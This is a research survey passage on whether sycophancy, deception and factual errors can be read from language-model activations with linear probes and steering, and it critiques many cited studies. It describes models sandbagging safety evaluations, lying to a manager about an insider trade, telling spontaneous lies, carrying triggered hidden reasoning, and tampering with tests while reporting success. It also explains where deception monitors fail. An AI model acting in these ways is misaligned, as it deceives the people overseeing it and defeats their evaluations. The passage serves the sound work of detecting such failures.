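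The number of anchors is harder to explain. If all 1,462 sycophantic anchors were in the 101 sycophantic traces, each trace would average 14 or 15 anchors in about 20 sentences. But a share between 0 and 1 can fall by 0.5 only twice before it has to rise again. A 20-sentence trace can therefore contain at most 14 such falls, and only if the other six sentences each raise the share from 0 to 1. Anchors that common also couldn't cluster 5–15% of the way into the trace, where Duszenko finds them.

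Spreading the anchors over all 509 traces doesn't solve the problem. Let p_k be the chance of a right answer after sentence k. Averaged over everything the model might write next, p_{k+1} equals p_k, because the current chance already takes all those continuations into account. It follows that the squared changes along a trace have a limited average sum:

E[(p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …] = E[p_final²] − p₀² ≤ p₀ − p₀² ≤ 1/4

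Every anchor of either kind contributes at least (1/2)² = 1/4, so traces can average at most one anchor each, but the reported total of 1,822 is an average of 3.6 per trace. Estimating each chance from 20 rollouts adds noise, but noise alone rarely produces a change of 50 points.

Perhaps the labels don't follow the published formula, or the count includes sentences from elsewhere. Some of the listed anchors, such as "I want to keep the tone encouraging", don't look like sentences that would overturn an answer. The data are public, so a recount should be possible. Until then, it is safer to read the Llama result as a difference between sentences in traces that go wrong and other sentences.

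### Commitment to the right answer is readable too, but not linearly

Duszenko also trained models to predict how strongly the reasoning favors the right answer or the user's suggestion at each sentence, measured as the logarithm of P(right answer)/P(user's suggestion). This quantity is positive when the right answer is more probable and negative when the suggestion is. Duszenko scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in this quantity that they explain.

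| Model | Linear R² | Nonlinear R² |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 0.14 | 0.58 |

The nonlinear predictor is a small neural network. Its advantage suggests that much of the information about the model's leaning is in the activations but not along any one direction, so the weak result for correct anchors could be a limit of linear probes. Training a nonlinear probe to distinguish correct anchors from neutral sentences would test this. Some of the nonlinear predictor's advantage may be memorization, though, if sentences from the same conversation fell on both sides of the train-test split.

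### Genuine agreement has its own direction

The best counterexample to the asymmetry comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues. In the conversations above, the user is always wrong, so a correct answer always means disagreeing. Vennemeyer and colleagues also included users who are right, which let them compare sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a wrong claim, with genuine agreement, where it repeats a correct one.

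Their data cover arithmetic and eight sets of simple factual statements. Their knowledge filter is stricter than Duszenko's. The model has to give the right answer in at least 80% of 50 neutral samples and assign it at least about 2.7 times the probability of the next best answer. For each behavior, they took the difference between the mean activation at the end of replies that show it and the mean at the end of all other replies.

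In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement are nearly identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). They start to diverge around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine is only 0.07. From layer 30 they partly converge again. In layers 20–30, the AUROC for telling the two behaviors apart is over 0.97.

In the late layers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method correctly classified 92.5% of sycophantic agreements and 94.2% of genuine ones, so correct behavior was, if anything, slightly easier to recognize.

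Both directions also work for steering. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, when Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic direction or subtracted the genuine one. Brackets show the largest side effects on the other behaviors they tracked.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) |
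| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) |

Half of the users' claims were right, so each behavior could change by up to about 50 points. In the two Qwen models, the sycophantic direction had at least 1.9 times the effect of the genuine one, which is some support for an asymmetry in causal control, but the Llama results provide none.

These results don't require a special mechanism for genuine agreement. Suppose the activations encode just two things at right angles: a shift **a** for agreeing with the user and a shift **c** for giving a correct answer. With equal numbers of the four possible combinations, the difference in means for sycophantic agreement is proportional to a − c, and for genuine agreement to a + c. The cosine between them is

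(|a|² − |c|²) / (|a|² + |c|²)

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.99 when c is about 7% as long as a, and 0.07 when c is about 93% as long. So the directions would become less similar as the model computed whether the answer was correct.

This reading would also explain the selective steering. Adding a − c pushes the model both to agree and to be wrong. When the user is wrong, both pushes favor sycophancy, but when the user is right, they work against each other. The failure and the correct behavior would then be different combinations of the same two features, and neither would be easier to read than the other.

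The experiment has limits. The unsteered model almost never agreed with a wrong claim, so the sycophantic replies must have been supplied for it to read, and its activations may partly reflect reading a false statement. The signal is also concentrated at the last token. In the 70B Llama model, the AUROC there was 0.97 for arithmetic and 1.00 for factual claims, but two tokens earlier it was 0.68 and 0.56. Without a neutral class, the study can show that genuine agreement is readable but not how far each behavior lies from ordinary text.

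The effects are much smaller on harder material. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested questions that invite common misconceptions, without a knowledge filter. Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of replies, and steering along the sycophantic direction only moved this rate between 45.3% and 52.7%. Genuine agreement started at 6.2%, and steering along its own direction moved it between 5.3% and 9.1%. In longer conversations where users repeatedly pressed a false belief, steering along the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine direction.

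### One direction or several

The idea that failures are compact and correct behavior is diffuse depends on sycophancy being fairly unified. Flattery, at least, seems to be separate from agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the direction for praising the user has a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement, and that steering along it has little effect on agreement. A single "sycophancy" vector, such as the persona vector used to monitor a model's character, can still shift both flattery and agreement if its training examples mix them.

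The steering results in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* suggested that giving in on facts and giving in on opinions have more in common in Gemma than in Llama. The same study tested whether probes transfer between the two. In its conversations, the model first corrects the user or takes a neutral position, and the user replies with a flat objection such as "No, that's not right." Probes trained on one kind of case had these AUROCs on each:

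| Training data | Gemma-3-12B, facts | Gemma-3-12B, opinions | Llama-3.1-8B, facts | Llama-3.1-8B, opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The steering directions for the two kinds have a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Even in Llama, though, a single direction separates sycophantic from other replies in both settings (last row), so the two kinds have something in common despite the low cosine. Transfer is poor because a probe trained on one kind relies on features that don't carry over to the other.

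Wording may explain some of the probes' performance here too. In Gemma, a text classifier reached 0.97 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, almost as high as the probes. In Llama, it reached 0.88 and 0.84.

Treating the two kinds of sycophancy separately did make steering more effective in Llama. Steering with one combined direction could lower sycophancy to 11% for facts and 14% for opinions without spoiling the replies. Using two directions with separate strengths lowered the rates to 9% and 7%.

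Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive instead. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, each under four system prompts. Three prompts described personas with different motives for agreeing (warmth, winning approval or avoiding conflict), and the fourth was neutral. For each situation, they subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt from the activations under the other three to remove what the situation contributes.

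Linear probes separated the three modes perfectly from layer 14 on, while a language model judging the replies identified the condition only 57.8% of the time. Because the probes could have been detecting the system prompts, Jain and colleagues also ran a version without personas, in which only the situation pushed the model toward one mode or another. Probes in that version reached 96.7% accuracy, but they could have been detecting the kind of situation. Transfer between the two versions was initially poor and reached 81.7% at layer 22 after a correction for the average effect of the persona prompts.

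Although the three modes are separate, they share a dominant direction and differ mainly along directions with less variance. Adding a mode's leading eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioral shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing such directions from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7%. So even when a failure has a compact, readable signal, the model may also produce that failure in other ways.

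The neutral prompt was also closer to some of the three modes than to others. In 84.7% of cases, the nearest sycophantic activation belonged to the conflict-avoiding persona. Conflict avoidance will therefore look less distinctive than approval-seeking when measured from that baseline. Any comparison that treats a model's ordinary state as neutral could be skewed in the same way.

### Where the signal comes from

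Detecting sycophancy in the residual stream doesn't show which parts of the model produce it. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions and then said "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" In Gemma-3-4B, a residual-stream probe was 99.6% accurate at distinguishing replies that abandoned a correct answer from replies that kept it. Many of the sycophantic replies open with an apology, so some of that accuracy may come from detecting the apologies.

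Steering along the residual-stream direction barely changed the share of correct answers that the model abandoned, which went from 40.7% to 41.2%. Steering a small set of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention step, reduced it to 34.4%. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering the heads reduced it from 51.7% to 25.0%, although steering along random directions in the heads also reduced it, to 42.7%.

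Genadi and colleagues compared the sycophancy directions in these heads with truthfulness directions from earlier work. The average cosine was −0.22. Steering toward truthfulness made the first and second answers more accurate but didn't change how often the model gave in. In the model they tested, sycophancy is therefore not simply the reverse of truthfulness.

Noël's *Belief Without Justification* locates the cause in MLP weights instead. In ten of the eleven models tested, which ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters, the dominant directions of a single MLP weight matrix controlled sycophancy. Weakening those directions reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening them raised it by 18 points on neutral inputs. The edit failed in Mistral-7B, where the effect was spread across many directions. Genadi and colleagues had found MLP steering ineffective, but they added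 a probe's direction to the MLP's output rather than changing its weights. Both findings could be right if the heads pass on the user's objection and the MLP helps determine how much it affects the answer.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same few attention heads signaled that a statement was wrong, whether the model was judging it in isolation or facing a user who believed it. Silencing those heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads evidently help the model disagree when a user is wrong. A probe that picks up their signal could look like a sycophancy detector if its non-sycophantic examples all involved users who were right, but it would also fire when the model corrects a user's mistake.

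## Deception compared with honesty

To build a deception probe, researchers usually record a model's activations under two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and look for a direction that separates them. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known probe of this kind. It seemed to work well even on lies that the model had not been instructed to tell, which would suggest that different kinds of deception share a pattern in the activations. Later tests were much less favorable, and in some studies honest activations resemble each other more than deceptive ones do.

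### How to build a deception probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the method and retest it. They insert a simple statement, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth, into two conversations as the model's reply. They use the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) to tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one conversation and a deceptive person doing so in the other. The model doesn't write the reply, so the words are identical in both.

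The researchers then train a logistic probe to predict which instruction came before the reply, using the residual-stream activations at one layer. They leave out the last five tokens of each reply, so the remaining text may be only "The blue whale is the". The probe therefore can't work by detecting a true or false statement and has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on conversations in which the model had a reason to deceive. In one, it plays a trading agent that acts on an inside tip, then has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, a behavior called sandbagging. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests like these. But it also flagged some completely honest replies, and later studies found that it often flagged fiction and role-play.

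Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and tested it on ten datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689, and on sandbagging it was only 0.518. Some of the drop may be due to the choice of model. Yet when they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations differ between honest and deceptive replies within a dataset, but the direction from the two instructions often misses that difference.

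In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found the same pattern in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They used four tests from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that differ in subject and in the model's reason for telling them. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic probe trained on other material, at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model.

| The lie | Layer at 20% | Layer at 66% | Ceiling |
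|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, as instructed | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

The ceiling comes from probes trained on half of each test and scored on the other half. These probes read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive, so they may have had more information than the transferred probe. The transferred probe averaged 0.47 across both layers and all four tests, compared with a ceiling of 0.93.

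The probe's AUROC of 0.13 is far from chance, since reversing the probe's sign would raise it to 0.87. The probe consistently ranks false denials of dangerous knowledge as more honest than truthful answers, perhaps because the denials resemble refusals, which are normal for an assistant. If so, the direction tracks something that accompanies lying in the training data but honesty in the test data.

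### What a pair of instructions leaves out

Even a perfect probe of this kind couldn't show that honesty is diffuse, because it has no neutral class. The deceptive instruction may have changed the activations while the honest one left them as they were, or the other way round. Recording activations on the same statements with no instruction would help settle this, but the result would still describe the effects of two instructions, which may differ from the effects of being honest or deceptive without being told to.

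The instructions can also differ in ways unrelated to honesty. In *Rift* (2026), the prompts asking for a lie averaged 72.9 tokens and the honest ones 42.8, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting length. *Rift* therefore padded the honest prompts with neutral filler until the lengths matched. Under this control, the probe still transferred between languages, but results were mixed for transfer between model families.

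A more direct test uses lies that the model tells without being instructed to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios that contained a fact and an incentive to hide it, and compared the results with instructed lies. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, against about 0.01 for random directions. They therefore overlap substantially but are not interchangeable.

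A probe trained on spontaneous lies distinguished instructed lies from honest replies with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed lies reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous ones. This is a problem because researchers usually train probes on instructed lies, which are easy to collect, and then use them to look for spontaneous ones. Luikham suggests that the subtler signal in spontaneous lies may generalize better, or that their noisier labels kept the probe from relying on details of the setting.

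Luikham trained a three-way probe on instructed replies and applied it to spontaneous ones. The probe correctly labeled 99.5% of the honest replies but only 16.4% of the fabrications and 39.3% of the omissions. These figures mostly show that the learned boundary was in the wrong place for spontaneous lies, rather than that honesty is easier to detect, because a probe that labeled every reply honest would score 100%, 0% and 0%.

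Luikham also found steering directions for both kinds of lie, which worked best when taken from the last token of the prompt. Subtracting the instructed direction cut the average omission score on spontaneous prompts from 49.7 to 17.4 out of 100, and subtracting the spontaneous direction cut it to 14.0. Yet at layer 35 the two directions were almost at right angles (cosine 0.008), and a probe for spontaneous deception at that token was barely better than chance. A direction that changes how much a model deceives can therefore be a poor choice for detecting deception.

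### One kind of deception or several

Natarajan and colleagues tested whether deception has a single direction by writing instruction pairs for 16 types of it, including bluffing, concealment and forgery, and seven control pairs for behavior such as joking or admitting ignorance. They trained one probe on each pair and compared the probes' scores on the same replies. The probes fell into five clusters:

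- Evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies, with an average correlation of 0.85.
- Bluffing, concealment, impersonation, overt lies, partial truths and dishonesty under pressure (0.53).
- Backstabbing, hoaxes and pretense (0.59).
- Counterfeiting, on its own.
- The seven controls.

These clusters are sometimes summarized as five kinds of deception, which is a little misleading. One cluster contains no deception and another contains only one probe, which leaves three groups of related types. The correlation of 0.53 in the second group is also too low to treat its members as interchangeable.

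Matching the probe to the type of lie helped much more on some tests than on others. In the table, "MASK" is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say when asked neutrally.

| Test | Standard probe | Best targeted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
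| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The best targeted probes averaged 0.797 across all ten datasets. This figure is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing its results. In a fairer check, they chose a probe using half of a dataset and tested all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. They also wrote new test scenarios for each type. The matching probe ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, when about three would be expected by chance.

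The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, while the choice of factual statements explained only 2.5%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the subject of the lie. But the figures would look much the same if the probes detected features of the instructions themselves. In one reply, a model acting as a Boeing spokesperson truthfully admitted a problem that its instructions encouraged it to play down, and the standard probe flagged the admission as deceptive. This suggests that the probes detect features of the instructions at least some of the time.

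Different instances of deception may not share a direction in a model's activations. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare deception to a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may play discovered attacks often enough for an opponent to notice, even though it finds each one by searching possible continuations and has no internal feature for them. Deception in a language model could likewise be a pattern in its behavior without a common internal cause. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work exactly like this, but the example shows that a description of behavior can be useful even if no direction corresponds to it.

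Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, looked for a shared signal in the characters a model can play. They had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answer questions as eight deceptive personas, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker and a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each persona into one vector, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which these vectors vary most. The first component separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones, and a similar experiment separated sycophantic personas from critical ones.

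The next experiment used ten datasets, five on deception and five on sycophancy. Probes trained on activations projected onto the first three components transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes trained on the full activations, although some did worse on the kind of data they were trained on. Components from a combined set of deceptive and sycophantic personas also improved transfer between the two behaviors, most where the ordinary probes had transferred worst.

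A few dimensions therefore seem to capture something that many harmful behaviors share. This is a weaker claim than saying that deception has a single direction. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, with good transfer within each group and poor transfer between them, while the deception datasets showed no such clear grouping.

### Evidence that honesty is the tighter class

Mahadik and Skapars found that the harmless personas clustered more tightly than the harmful ones. If deception were compact and honesty diffuse, the deceptive personas should have clustered more tightly instead. The model's default assistant persona lay near the harmless group.

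The choice of characters may partly explain why honest states are more alike than deceptive ones. Nearly all the honest characters stand for full disclosure, while the deceptive ones include some that hide facts, some that exploit them and some that control when they are revealed. A more informative comparison starts from the default assistant, whose activations change little when it takes on an honest character and a lot when it takes on a deceptive one. This would make deception easier to distinguish from the model's ordinary state. But the default assistant is already mostly honest, so it is not a neutral baseline for comparing the two.

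In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed case that honesty is more coherent than deception. They gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and if you correct the mistake, you lose a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends one of two options, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Reasoning generally made the models more likely to recommend honesty.

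Yuan and colleagues then paraphrased the dilemmas, sampled new answers and added random noise to the activations. Deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. They conclude that deception is metastable, meaning that the model can settle into it but a small disturbance is enough to move the model out of it.

The resampling result, however, follows from how common honest answers are. Take two independent answers to the same dilemma. A deceptive answer followed by an honest one is exactly as likely as an honest one followed by a deceptive one, so

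(flip rate of deceptive answers) / (flip rate of honest answers) = (share of honest answers) / (share of deceptive answers)

The models favored honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered without reasoning. If a perturbation leaves that share unchanged, deceptive answers must flip about four times as often as honest ones, whatever the geometry of the activations. Paraphrasing should leave the share unchanged if the original wording is no different in kind from the others, and noise may do so too. A perturbation that raises the share of honest answers would be better evidence that deception is unstable. Reasoning does raise it, which gives some support to the idea that the models drift toward honesty.

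Luikham's steering experiment has the same problem. Adding random directions turned an average of 35% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies. But the model rarely fabricated, and Luikham selected cases in which it had, so many would probably have changed on a second attempt without steering.

Comparisons between equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers avoid this problem. Yuan and colleagues took the last-layer activation just before the model named its choice and compared pairs of answers that recommended the same kind of behavior and the same letter. In Gemma 3 12B, honest pairs had an average cosine of 0.94 and deceptive pairs 0.88. If each answer is a shared center plus independent variation, the cosine is about

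|center|² / (|center|² + variance)

The variance was therefore about 6% of the squared length of the center for honest answers and 14% for deceptive ones, so deceptive answers were roughly twice as spread out by this measure.

They also moved step by step from one activation to the other and checked whether the probability of the chosen letter stayed above 0.5. In Gemma, all 192 paths between honest answers passed this test, but only 161 of the 192 paths between deceptive answers did. The failure rate for deceptive paths was therefore 16%, although the figure in the paper's text is 14%. In Qwen3-4B, all paths passed. With strong added noise, 172 honest and 164 deceptive paths passed, a difference that could be due to chance.

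Yuan and colleagues suggest that deception in Gemma occupies disconnected islands. That is hard to reconcile with how a model turns its final activation into an answer. After a rescaling step, it takes the dot product of the activation h with a fixed vector u for each possible token. The chosen letter A has a probability above 0.5 exactly when

Σ exp((u_j − u_A) · h) < 1

where the sum runs over every other token j. The left side is a convex function of h, so if two points satisfy the condition, so does every point on the line between them. The study used a curved path, but this only moves the points outward, which makes the sum smaller. A path between two last-layer outputs that are both above 0.5 therefore can't drop below it.

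The 31 failures must have another cause. Some deceptive answers may have started with a probability below 0.5, or the activations may have passed through further computation, such as the last layer, after the interpolation. Adding noise left the number of surviving deceptive paths at exactly 161, which would fit the first explanation. The difference in cosine is the stronger evidence that the deceptive states are more varied.

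### How a scattered class can still be easy to detect

A failure can form separate clusters and still be detectable along one direction. Suppose that honest answers lie within 1 of the point (0, 0), and deceptive answers lie within 1 of either (4, 5) or (4, −5). If the first coordinate is the score, honest answers score at most 1 and deceptive ones at least 3, so the AUROC is 1.

The two deceptive groups are 10 apart, while no two honest answers are more than 2 apart. The model might even give an honest answer at (4, 0), the point halfway between the groups. The probe would wrongly flag that answer as deceptive, but this wouldn't affect the AUROC if real answers never fall there. Deception scores poorly on concentration in this example because the participation ratio of its two shifts is 1.9 out of a possible 2.

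Yuan's results therefore don't rule out a linear deception detector, and a good detector wouldn't show that deceptive states are compact. The study measured how stable and similar the answers were, not how well honest or deceptive answers can be separated from a neutral class. It also asked models what someone should do in a dilemma. A model that recommends keeping quiet about a teammate's work is giving bad advice, but it isn't necessarily deceiving the person it advises.

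Yuan and colleagues also asked another model to predict the final recommendation from the reasoning alone, with the decision cut off. It identified about 97% of the honest outcomes but only 53% of the deceptive ones. They describe the 53% as chance, but the model predicted deception in only 3% of honest cases. With equal numbers of each, a prediction of deception was therefore right about 95% of the time. The reasoning often reveals that a deceptive recommendation is coming, and when it doesn't, the predictor defaults to honesty.

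### Knowing when a model intends to deceive

All these comparisons require correctly labeled examples. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have them for strategic deception, meaning deception that serves a goal. They identify three main difficulties.

A model's deceptive behavior may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to, and a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may do so with little or no planning. To show that a model deceives strategically, researchers would have to change what its target appears to believe and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

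The model may be playing a role. In one MASK scenario, it acts as a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to send such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answers weren't lies.

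The choice of deceptive examples can distort the comparison with honesty. If the examples include reflexes, role-play and sincere mistakes, their activations will look scattered even if the activations for strategic deception are compact. If the examples all follow the same instruction to lie, their activations may look compact because of the instruction.

Researchers can avoid having to establish intent by looking for statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally, asked them again under pressure, and treated contradictions as possible lies. When a stronger model reviewed these cases with access to the correct answers, about a quarter of the labels changed. They then fine-tuned models to judge whether a reply was a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types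 of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on new types. These detectors aren't linear probes, so their failure to generalize isn't just a limitation of using a single direction.

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* that the neutral answer may not be reliable either. They instead gave 16 models logic puzzles about who can contact whom through a chain of acquaintances. One score measures how often a model gets a long puzzle wrong but then correctly answers a simpler question about part of the same chain. Another measures whether its errors consistently favor one conclusion. Wu and colleagues treat high values on both as evidence of deception, because guessing should not consistently favor one conclusion and a false belief should affect both questions. But a model that assumes long chains are complete, and checks only short ones, would also score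 high on both. The scores rose with difficulty in most models, which would also happen if the models were relying on shortcuts.

Training a hidden behavior into a model gives cleaner labels. *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026) did this with a small GPT-2 that reasons in continuous thoughts, which are vectors it feeds back into itself without turning them into words. One trigger in the prompt started immoral reasoning, and a second allowed that reasoning to affect the answer. With only the first trigger, 91.7% of the answers were still moral. Ramjee trained a probe to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. The probe could also distinguish prompts with only the first trigger from prompts with neither, with 89.4% accuracy at the first thought and 58.3% at the sixth.

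Ramjee interprets this as a harmful plan that the model later suppresses. But in both comparisons, only one side contains the first trigger, so the probe could be detecting a trace of that trigger in the thoughts nearest to it. A second trigger that doesn't affect the reasoning would help test this. Even if the probe detects immoral reasoning, the behavior is a trained response to a cue, which Smith and colleagues would hesitate to call strategic.

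Written reasoning can be clearer evidence when a model states a plan to deceive. But labeling by such statements counts all unspoken deception as honest, and a probe trained on those labels may detect only the words of the plan. Smith and colleagues consider it more promising to study models that act as well as talk, because an action can show what a model believes when its statements conflict. Such cases are harder to explain as fiction, though a model that tampers with a test and reports success may have learned only that this earns a reward.

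## Factual errors compared with correct answers

A sycophantic or deceptive model usually has the right answer available and gives a different one, whereas a model that says the capital of Australia is Sydney may not have the right answer available. Comparing factual errors with correct answers can therefore help explain why some failures are easy to read in activations. If all failures are easy to read, errors should be easier to read than correct answers. If the readable signal comes from suppressing an available answer, ordinary mistakes should lack it. Most studies of factual error compare wrong answers only with right ones, without a neutral class, so they test these predictions indirectly.

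### Truth, correctness and confidence

The word "truthfulness" covers three properties that a probe might detect. Truth is a property of a statement that the model reads, whoever wrote it. Correctness is whether the model's own answer to a question is right. "Sydney is in Australia" is true, but it is not a correct answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" Confidence is how strongly the model favors its answer, right or wrong.

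Marks and Tegmark gave their models ready-made statements, so the direction they found represents whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes this encoded truth as consistency with most of the training data. On that account, a model could encode a widely repeated misconception as true. The paper also notes that a model's predictions sometimes don't match the encoding.

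*No Answer Needed* (2025) points out that predicting correctness before the model answers is a different task from detecting an error. No error exists at that stage, so a probe can only identify questions the model is likely to get wrong.

*Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later chose whether to pass the answer on to a user or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness, while the calibrated probabilities of the answer's tokens did track correctness. In the paper's own dialogues, the readout of a fixed probe on Qwen2.5-7B moved with the answer the model kept. A probe trained to detect truth may therefore partly detect the model's commitment to an answer.

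### How well probes detect errors

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the end of the prompt and at the next four positions, then trained logistic probes to predict whether the answer was wrong. For comparison, they calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens, adjusted for length. The table gives AUROCs.

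| Model | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence does better than the probes in the five larger models. For the two largest, the gaps are 0.157 and 0.087 in the paper's text but 0.101 and 0.081 in its table, and confidence is ahead in both. The comparison favors the probes, because each probe result is the best of five positions.

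Roy and colleagues argue that probes have the advantage of being able to flag a question before the model writes anything. In Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC was 0.663 at the end of the prompt and 0.580 four positions later. They say this drop remains significant after a correction for testing seven models, but its p-value of 0.012 is above the required 0.05/7, or 0.007. The early signal may still be useful, but it is weak, at 0.60 to 0.66 in the four largest models. It is also evidence that the question is hard rather than that the model has made an error.

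Medical questions seem to give better results. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested four models on four medical datasets and report AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. But they pooled datasets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA got 75% of one wrong and 7% of another, so a probe could score well by recognizing which dataset a question came from.

The published counts make it possible to work out how far that would get. Suppose a detector knows only the dataset and gives every question in it the same score, the dataset's error rate. Its AUROC would be:

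| Model | Reported probe | Knowing only the dataset | Probes within single datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66–0.95 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58–0.94 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59–0.78 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79–0.97 |

For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, the pooled figure is hardly better than what knowing the dataset alone would give. Results within single datasets are more informative. They show a real signal in Llama and a weak one in the other three models on the two sets of exam questions, where the AUROC is between 0.58 and 0.72.

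### Do activations contain more than the output?

Factual errors would resemble sycophancy if models often encoded the right answer while giving a wrong one. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites some evidence that this happens, a study by Gekhman and colleagues in which models encoded more correct facts than they expressed. In some cases, a model ranked the right answer first internally but consistently failed to produce it.

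More recent comparisons suggest that such cases are less common than they seem. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the mean hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions and used this direction to choose answers on multiple-choice tests. On three knowledge tests, across 12 models, it was less accurate than the best output-based method in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26.0 points.

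The exception was TruthfulQA, the collection of questions that invite misconceptions, where the direction beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Cho and colleagues found the same split. On TruthfulQA, asking four models how likely an answer was to be true gave AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64, while probes gave 0.80 to 0.94. On three other question sets, the two approaches were about equal in Qwen2-7B. This would make sense if models are confidently wrong about misconceptions, because their confidence then wouldn't indicate whether an answer is correct.

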